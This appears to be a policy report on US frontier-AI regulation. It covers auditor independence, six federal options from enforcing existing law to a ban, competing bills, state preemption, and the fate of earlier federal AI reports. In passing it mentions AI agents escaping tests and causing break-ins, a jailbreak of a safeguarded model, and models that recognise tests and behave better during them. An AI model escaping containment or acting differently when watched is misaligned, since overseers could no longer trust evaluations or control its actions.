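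### Who checks the safeguards

Audits are supposed to find weak safeguards before they fail, whereas incident reports reveal them only afterward. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California's law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since adopted two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a public registry of them. A sponsor quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* said that industry can't "grade its own homework", but the laws don't require AI companies to hire an auditor.

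Illinois law requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices starting in 2028. Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this. The auditor must understand frontier AI safety, can't have a financial interest in the company and can't receive pay that depends on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These provisions settle several questions that the Accord leaves open, and the six signatories could copy them into their contracts now.

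An Illinois auditor checks only whether a company followed the required procedures. A company could pass by writing a safety plan and following it, even if the plan was poor. The Accord, as written, is better on this point because its auditors are to assess whether the controls work.

The simplest arrangement is for each company to choose and pay its own auditor. It can start immediately, taxpayers pay nothing, and the company can grant access by contract. But an auditor who wants to be hired again may avoid giving bad news.

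*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. AI auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check would face the same temptation, and their work would be harder to recheck because judging a model's safeguards is far harder than measuring smoke.

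Government-appointed auditors wouldn't depend on the company they audit for their next contract. But the government would struggle to match the salaries AI companies pay, and its auditors could face political pressure to go easy on a company the Pentagon relies on or to punish one whose chief executive has annoyed the President. A single government team would also miss the same problems at every company.

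American financial law combines private auditors with public oversight. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress let public companies keep paying their auditors but made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and created a board to register and inspect audit firms. MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor has suggested a similar system for AI, in which outside auditors would report to company boards and officials could still verify the results and take enforcement action. The weakness is that the government would see the auditors' findings only if the company shared them or an official asked.

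A better version would have companies pay into a common fund and CAISI assign auditors from an approved list. Each auditor would send the full report to the board and to CAISI on the same day. It would take a law to compel every developer to take part, but the six signatories could agree to it without one. They would probably object to showing their trade secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. Confidentiality agreements and on-site inspections would address most of that objection, and letting companies reject an auditor who also works for a competitor would address more of it.

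Wright told MeriTalk that auditors should see the underlying records, including what data a company used to train its models, how the models changed over time and what they did after release. But records won't show whether anyone is watching them. To test that, an auditor could run an unannounced drill in which a harmless program imitates a forbidden action inside the company's systems, then record how long the monitoring team takes to notice and who they tell. Repeating the drill every few months would show whether the company could now catch in hours something like the police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days.

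## Choosing the federal role

Once the Force has weighed AI's risks and benefits, it must tell the President what the federal government should do about them. The table lists six options, starting with the one that requires the least from the government. Most serious proposals combine several of these options.

| Option | Legal authority | Who would act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law | Consumer-protection and criminal statutes | FTC and Justice Department | FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
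| Set standards and purchasing rules | The President's authority over agencies and federal contracts | CAISI for standards, departments that buy AI for contracts | CAISI's voluntary tests; the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Require disclosure | A statute | Commerce Department | California's SB 53; the FRONTIER Act in Congress |
| Require approval | A statute or, in some cases, export-control law | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 |
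| Run a national project | A statute and a large appropriation | Energy Department or Pentagon | None yet for frontier models |
| Pause or ban development | A statute | A new department | The Sanders–Casar bill |

### Enforcing existing law

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

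The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and it has used this power against companies that took poor care of customers' data. It could argue that a developer whose agents escape from a test was careless in the same way. Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable for any harm if a hack results.

But the FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The Philadelphia police who received a false tip were not Anthropic's customers in any ordinary sense. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek a fine if the company breaks it.

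The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force focuses mainly on people who misuse AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it with a memo on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The memo, which a National Law Review article quotes at length, tells the task force to organise the department's civil and criminal cases, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on how to judge a company's compliance. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The article predicts that this will slow cases down, although the memo lets prosecutors skip notification in an emergency.

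ExecutiveGov reports that the task force also absorbed the staff and open cases of the department's earlier AI task force, which was set up in January to challenge state AI laws. The same group therefore coordinates both AI crime prosecutions and the federal challenge to those laws.

Neither agency can do much about a dangerous model if its developer is honest about the danger. Suppose a company finds that its new model would help a novice make a pathogen, says so publicly and releases it anyway. The company has deceived nobody, and prosecutors would have no obvious crime to charge until someone used the model. The FTC could call the release unfair, but the model would already be in use while the agency tried to persuade a court. The accidental break-ins of 2026 are also hard to prosecute, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires an intentional intrusion.

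Existing law already applies to every company, including those that did not sign the Accord, and courts know how to interpret it. Its major weakness is that it mostly provides remedies after harm has occurred, which is acceptable when a database leaks but would be no use in a catastrophe.

### Standards and purchasing rules

The government can write safety requirements into its own contracts. A department that buys AI could require the seller to report break-ins within 72 hours and let an auditor run surprise drills. Congress gave presidents broad authority over federal purchasing in 1949, so this needs no new law. This approach also fits the administration's four-page National AI Policy Framework of March 2026, which recommends relying on existing agencies rather than creating a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

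Contracts let officials try a rule on companies that have agreed to it. If a 72-hour reporting deadline produces useless reports, officials can change it in the next contract without waiting for Congress.

However, a buyer writes contracts to suit its own needs. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk after tense talks about how the military could use its models, and Anthropic sued. Whoever was right, other developers have learned that they can lose federal business by arguing with the government over the use of a model. Contracts also can't constrain a developer that doesn't want federal business.

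### Required disclosure

A disclosure law would make developers tell the government, and usually the public, how they test their models and what has gone wrong. They could still release any model they chose. California already has such a law, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would create a national one under the Commerce Department.

Disclosure is worth having whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%, because it produces evidence that could narrow that range. The case for every other option depends more on that probability, which is the number experts disagree about most.

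The main objection is that disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and released it with safeguards OpenAI had chosen itself. A disclosure law would have required the announcement but given no one the power to block the release.

### Approval before training or release

Under an approval rule, a developer would need an agency's consent to release a model or, in a stricter version, to start training one. In May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. The order Trump signed in June made early access voluntary instead.

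Requiring approval can stop a dangerous model before anyone misuses it, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best. But AI regulators have no test as reliable as a clinical trial. Some models show signs of recognising tests, and they may behave better during them. An agency could therefore approve dangerous models and hold up harmless ones. If it had to approve training, it would be judging a model that didn't exist yet. If it approved only releases, it would have missed most of the break-ins of 2026.

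### Export controls in place of a licence

The government has already come close to requiring approval once, without Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

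Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found what officials called a jailbreak, which gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos for some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for these and future models. He reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most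 powerful AI models*.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips. It gave Commerce enough leverage to obtain, in under three weeks, commitments about future models that no statute required. The threat of a second order gives those commitments a force that the Accord lacks. An official who believes a model is dangerous and has no licensing law to use may reasonably prefer an imperfect tool to none.

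Oversight through export-control orders would still make a poor permanent system. Anthropic's commitments are in a letter to one company, so a competitor can't learn from them what would lead to an order against it. The export-control statute exempts most Commerce decisions from the usual court review, so a company that feels unfairly treated has little choice but to bargain. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court already, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or political pressure.

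In the same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Export controls also leave much of the problem unaddressed, because they can keep a model from foreigners but can't readily stop a company's American employees from training one or using it internally. They can hurt defenders too. Anthropic originally gave Mythos to partners securing critical software, and the June order presumably interrupted some of that work.

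### A national project

The government could instead build the most advanced models itself, or take over the companies that do. The Supreme Court's ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills suggests that a president would need Congress's approval to take over a company. Congress would also have to pay, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. Anthropic's planned stock offering could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asianet Newsable. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Buying both would cost around $3 trillion. Building a rival laboratory would be much cheaper, but it would add another competitor.

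The federal government has no national project to build frontier models, though one Senate bill would have the Energy Department study nationalisation as an option. The best argument for nationalisation is that a single guarded laboratory, without competitors or investors, would be freer to stop when a test went badly. The best argument against it is that whoever ran the government would control the most powerful technology in the country, with no independent company left to refuse an order. A national project might also convince China that it had to start one.

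### A pause or a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

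Supporters of a ban argue that every weaker option depends on noticing a danger in time to correct it. If a system escaped human control for good, there might be no second chance. Some supporters work in the AI industry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the present course was an existential catastrophe.

The hardest objection to answer is that an American ban would bind only Americans. The bill would make international agreements US policy, but the United States and China have so far not agreed even on what counts as an AI incident. If China went ahead, the United States would give up its lead and still face the danger.

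The bill's definition of superintelligence is also a problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's text, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than researchers set.

The ban would also cover any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate such research. A company could therefore break the law just by possessing a model its engineers use every day.

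Congress could fix some of this by replacing the list of traits with measured thresholds. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republicans. It would be narrower but no easier to write. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so a mild form of what Casar wants to ban is arguably under way. The bill would need to define the point at which an engineer's use of AI to write code becomes a model designing its own successor.

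### Three bills compared

The Sanders–Casar bill has two main competitors. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models. In the House, Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, the most developed proposal for a federal framework.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 September 2025 | 23 July 2026 | September 2026 |
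| Covers | AI trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same threshold, with more duties for bigger developers | Superintelligence, its "precursors" and the most advanced AI |
| Agency | Energy Department | Commerce Department | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Main duty | Take part in government testing | Publish safety plans, report incidents, undergo audits | Build no superintelligence; pause advanced development until rules exist |
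| Power to stop a model | Only if the developer doesn't take part | Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | Ban, pause and approval before deployment |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers to take part in testing before they deploy an advanced system, but not to obtain a licence. They would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request, but they could fail every test and still release the model the next day. Licensing would come later, if at all, through a plan for permanent oversight that the Energy Department would have to send Congress within 360 days.

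That order makes good sense because Congress would see test results before deciding what a model must do to pass. But at METR's doubling time, time horizons would grow about tenfold while the department prepared its plan. The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes. *Review* also predicts that the programme will become real regulation, whatever the sponsors call it, because developers would face fines for withholding information.

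Some of the bill's definitions are too loose to be useful. It counts any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions as a "loss-of-control scenario", including a chatbot answering in English after a user's employer told it to write in French. Its ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a developer that refused to take part would pay fines but could keep using its model internally.

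The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

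This is a much better version of what Commerce did to Anthropic in June. The act would also make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future Commerce Secretary therefore probably could not use export controls for that purpose, but might still try by citing ordinary espionage.

The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The result of that calculation can vary 500-fold across a plausible range of probabilities. The assessor would also be a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, which creates a risk of the problem that researchers found among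 pollution auditors in Gujarat. The act requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to report each year on the assessors' independence, but having Commerce assign the assessors would be simpler.

Several narrower bills could pass alone or as parts of a larger one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

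### What the elections changed

In the next Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the Senate's 100, according to Lau and colleagues. All the bills above lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If Trump lets legislators see the Force's report, due on 12 February, it could reach them while they are still rewriting their proposals.

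The new majorities are large enough to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but not to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If everyone voted, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. Trump wrote in September that AI destroying humanity was a "hoax", and he has shown no enthusiasm for signing a regulatory bill.

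Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal has probably gained the most. It already has a Republican sponsor, and Marsha Blackburn, another Republican senator, included a programme with the same name in her own draft framework. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote even before the elections. In their letter, they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

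The FRONTIER Act's prospects are harder to judge. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and would override only weaker state laws. House Democrats can pass this version by themselves. But the original offered companies a single national rule in exchange for audits, and without that offer, it may be harder to win the four Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate.

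The Sanders–Casar bill still has very little chance of becoming law under this President, and its main effect may be to make mandatory audits look moderate by comparison.

These estimates would change if the Force recommended a statute and Trump agreed. He could point to the Accord, which allows for future laws. Congress could also attach a short provision to the annual defence authorisation act, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

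### Washington and the states

AI companies have lobbied for years for a federal law that would override state AI laws. The Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. That December, Trump tried to achieve part of this by executive order. He told government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose laws it considered "onerous". National Law Review found that Commerce's review of those laws, due within 90 days, had stalled, along with related work at the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission.

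Politicians from both parties opposed the order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as saying that "an executive order can't block states". Six Democratic senators introduced a bill to cancel the order. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to federal efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

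The attorneys general have a practical stake in this because they enforce state law against AI companies. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October for allegedly violating consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan first proposed barring states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Chip Roy, a conservative House Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. It would displace state rules on catastrophic risk, including those in California, New York and Illinois, but would not affect general consumer law or laws that protect children. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce the federal penalties, so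 they would lose less authority than state legislators.

The case for one national rule is especially strong for frontier models. A developer sells the same model in every state and can hardly follow one safety plan in California and another in New York. In practice, the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including residents of other states who had no vote for its legislators. The White House argues that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would weaken America in its competition with other countries, in a statement quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warns in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that the longer Congress waits, the more state laws it will have to displace.

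The strongest argument against preemption is about timing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observes that Congress can abolish state laws with one clause, while the federal replacement depends on test methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its minimum requirements and its rules for licensing assessors. If preemption took effect on signing, the state rules could disappear at least six months before their replacements were ready. The states have also done most of the experimenting so far. Illinois passed the country's first audit requirement, which starts in 2028, and Congress would learn more by letting it run than by cancelling it beforehand.

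A federal minimum that leaves states free to go further, as in Trahan's revision, avoids the gap but gives up the single rule. Congress could instead keep each state duty in place until the matching federal duty was in force. California, for example, would keep its reporting rule until Commerce was receiving and acting on reports. Companies would wait longer than they want for a national standard, which would give them a good reason to help Commerce finish it.

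### Which findings support which option

The choice among the six options depends on where the danger from AI arises, whether anyone can measure it and whether a mistake can be undone. A finding that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself favour any of them.

| If the Force finds that | The best-supported option is |
|---|---|
| AI mostly causes harms that have identifiable victims and that companies can pay for | Enforcing existing law |
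| good safeguards exist but companies use them unevenly | Standards and purchasing rules, then a statute for companies that hold out |
| officials lack reliable information about incidents and abilities | Required disclosure |
| some models could cause severe harm after release, and tests can identify them | Approval before release, above a capability threshold |
| the severe harm could begin during training or internal use | Approval before training, or an emergency power to stop a model |
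| competition or foreign theft makes private laboratories unsafe, and the government could run one more safely | A national project |
| loss of control is reasonably likely, no available safeguard would prevent it, and other major countries would also stop | A pause or a ban |

The evidence from 2026 already supports disclosure. Companies took weeks or months to discover or report break-ins, and officials still can't say how many went unnoticed. The evidence also supports giving the government some power to stop a model that is in testing or internal use, since most of the known incidents happened at those stages. Nothing public yet shows that the government could run a frontier laboratory more safely than the companies do. Whether a pause is justified depends on a risk that experts put at anywhere from negligible to more than 10% in a decade, and on a commitment from China that nobody has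 obtained.

An emergency power is also cheaper than routine approval if officials seldom use it. In the earlier invented example, a model brings $120 billion of benefits a year and companies release 20 models. Delaying every release by a month for review would cost about $200 billion. Stopping one model for 90 days would cost about $30 billion, and in a year without an emergency the power would cost almost nothing. The saving depends on somebody noticing the emergency, so the power would have to come with the disclosure rules that give the Commerce Secretary the information to know when to use it.

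## What became of earlier federal reports

Before the Force, a statutory commission, a group of senators, a House task force and the staffs of two presidents each listed things the federal government should do about AI. The lists date from 2021 onward, and enough time has passed to see what happened to them.

| Effort | Items on the list | Became policy | Failed or did not last |
|---|---|---|---|
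| NSCAI's final report, March 2021 | Dozens, with no official total | Federal job categories for software and data specialists | A national academy for digital civil servants |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 150 | Government testing of frontier models | Mandatory reports on the largest training runs |
| Senate working group's roadmap, May 2024 | Dozens, unnumbered | A law against AI-made intimate images | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research |
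| House task force's report, December 2024 | 89 | More computing power for researchers | A law to make that programme permanent |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 103, by one count | Published tests of Chinese models | A financial market for computing power |

### Adopted, carried out or effective

Officials adopt a recommendation when they commit to it in a law, an order or a memo. They carry it out when they do what it asks. The recommendation is effective if carrying it out leaves things better than they would otherwise have been. Adoption is often announced as if it proved that a recommendation was effective.

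The Pentagon has only partly put its principles for "responsible AI" into practice. In 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo setting out the six principles, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. A 2022 strategy split the work into 64 tasks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 29 were still incomplete by April 2026. The unit responsible had filled three of its ten posts.

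GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that a memo has less force than a department instruction. Ten projects are a small sample of several hundred, and some were at an early stage. The survey also does not show whether following the principles prevents accidents. To find that out, GAO would have to compare projects that follow them with similar ones that do not.

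The people who track recommendations can add to the confusion. The think tank FDD (2025) monitors the advice of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a cybersecurity body Congress created in 2018, and counts a recommendation as "implemented" once legislation containing it passes. By the other two measures, that recommendation may have achieved nothing yet. Even this kind of success can be temporary. According to the commission's *Annual Assessments*, the share of its 82 recommendations counted as fully implemented fell from 48% to 35% in one year.

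### The National Security Commission on AI

NSCAI was the most successful of the five at getting its advice into law, and much of that success came before its final report. *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (Simonite, 2021) reports that, by the commission's own count, the defence authorization act that Congress approved in December 2020 included 19 of its recommendations. NSCAI published its final report three months later.

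The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) decided to publish proposals every quarter instead of waiting for its final report. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* explained that the commissioners didn't want to miss the opportunity to influence the 2020 budget and authorization bills. The 756-page final report included draft bills and executive orders that politicians could copy. NSCAI then spent its last six months pressing for adoption. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that it planned to see some of the "low-hanging fruit" carried out in that time.

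The next year's act took up more of the NSCAI's recommendations. Nearly a dozen amendments in the House committee's version came directly from the commission, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. Several recommendations survived in the final act, according to *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a review by the think tank CNAS. One gave the Office of Personnel Management 270 days to create or update job categories for software and data specialists, which makes it easier for agencies to hire them. The office issued a data-science category in December 2021, the month the act became law, so its staff must have started work before the act required it.

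Congress did not take up NSCAI's proposal for a Digital Service Academy, a university that would train technologists for government much as West Point trains army officers. The CNAS analysts noted little discussion of it. The main reason is probably that an academy costs more than a job category, which a few officials can write in some months. An academy needs a campus, a faculty and money every year. An authorization act can tell an agency to do something, but the money generally has to come from a separate appropriations act.

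One recommendation that became law has since lost much of its effect. It required the director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, so that AI would get attention from the department's leaders. The Pentagon abolished the center in 2022. Its successor continued to report to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Emil Michael, who holds that post, is now a vice chair of the Force. The department may have had good reasons for the move, but anyone who counts the recommendation as a success should also say when the direct reporting ended.

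Congress also considered two NSCAI proposals that would have restrained the use of AI. One would have given each military service and national security agency a full-time senior official for responsible AI. The other would have required formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from AI systems involving Americans. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, lists neither proposal. The Pentagon's branches later appointed responsible-AI leads under the department's own strategy, partly carrying out the first proposal even though Congress had not adopted it.

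Congress's most useful step for anyone tracking what became of NSCAI's advice was to require the Pentagon to respond to it. The law, reproduced in ETO's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, required the Pentagon to report once a year for two years on every recommendation that concerned it. For each one, the Pentagon had to say whether it would act and give either a timetable and the resources it needed or its reasons for refusing. If it claimed to be doing the work already, it had to justify that claim. The reports went to the congressional defence committees, but the law did not require anyone to publish them.

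Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told Simonite that NSCAI was an "extraordinarily conflicted" body that wrote legislation from outside Congress. Some of its proposals did steer the Pentagon towards commercial technology suppliers, and several commissioners worked for such suppliers. Bajraktari answered that most of the 15 commissioners came from outside the industry and that Congress's response indicated the group had done its job. The first point is fair, but adoption is not evidence of quality, because Congress can adopt bad advice as easily as good advice, especially when it comes as a drafted bill.

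### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had an advantage over any report because the agencies it addressed were supposed to obey it. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counted 150 separate requirements in the order.

Counts of how many AI executive order deadlines agencies met vary with who did the counting and what evidence they could see. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reports the White House's claim that agencies had met every deadline after 90 days. Using public evidence, Stanford HAI could confirm only 11 of the 21 requirements the White House said were complete by then, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. GAO, which has a legal right to see agencies' records, checked 13 requirements on management and hiring and found that agencies had met them all, according to Government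 Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says* (2024).

All of these findings could be right, since an agency may do something without publishing it. Agencies probably met most of the deadlines, though the 13 that GAO checked may have been easier than average. Many of the tasks were small enough to finish in a few months. An official told Axios (2024) that agencies had met the latest deadlines at the one-year mark. The examples included prize competitions at the Veterans Affairs Department, a report from the attorney general and guidance for federal contractors. This is a good record of carrying out orders, but it is very weak evidence about whether AI became safer.

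Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later, he issued his own order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one, according to the text posted on CustomsMobile.

Much of Biden's AI policy survived under Trump. Trump's budget office replaced Biden's guidance on how agencies use and buy AI with two new memoranda, as GAO noted, but it kept the chief AI officers, the public lists of AI uses and extra safeguards for the riskiest uses. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to do much of the testing work in Biden's order, became CAISI in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee, CAISI's duties include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and making voluntary agreements with AI companies. The old institute did similar work. Commerce dropped "safety" from the name and also gave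 the unit the job of securing American dominance in international AI standards.

The order's most demanding requirement did not survive. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and safety test results. This was the closest the federal government has come to the mandatory reporting that the Force is now considering. Commerce proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because repealing one normally requires public notice and comment.

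The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. Legislators borrowed it even though the federal rule no longer existed, presumably because AI companies already knew it and nobody had agreed on a better one.

### Two reports from Congress

Four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, issued the Senate's roadmap after nine closed forums with executives, researchers and critics of the industry. It mostly encouraged Senate committees to consider legislation on a long list of subjects, and no official body has counted the results.

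The most expensive request in the Senate AI working group's May 2024 roadmap was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, a figure taken from NSCAI's 2021 final report. Neither group could appropriate the money itself, and Congress has never appropriated anything near that amount. Civilian agencies were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research at the time, and a 2023 budget deal had capped federal spending. Schumer, who led the working group, then lost control of the Senate's agenda when Republicans won a majority in November 2024.

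The clearest match between the roadmap and a later law is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The roadmap had supported considering a law on the subject.

The House task force's 89 recommendations have fared no better as legislation. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved several bills with similar proposals, which would have authorised a centre to test AI systems, set technical standards for DNA screening, paid for AI education in schools and established the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computing power and data. None had become law by January 2026, when the committee listed them again at a hearing.

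Much of the problem was timing. The task force reported on 17 December 2024, and that Congress ended 17 days later, so every unfinished bill had to start again in the next Congress. By then a new president had his own plans for AI.

The executive branch acted on some of the advice without a statute. The National Science Foundation has run the NAIRR as a pilot since 2024 and is now setting up a permanent operations centre for it. Trump created a task force on AI education by executive order in April 2025. Both fit the House recommendations, and both could end as easily as Biden's order did, because no law requires them to continue.

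No public tally seems to exist of how many of the 89 recommendations have been carried out. An earlier House panel, the Future of Defense Task Force, has one. Rep. Moulton's office (2023) judged that the government had fully or nearly carried out 14 of that panel's 55 recommendations and started on 34, while seven had stalled. Moulton had co-chaired the panel, so the count is more likely to be too generous than too harsh, but it gave legislators a list to debate.

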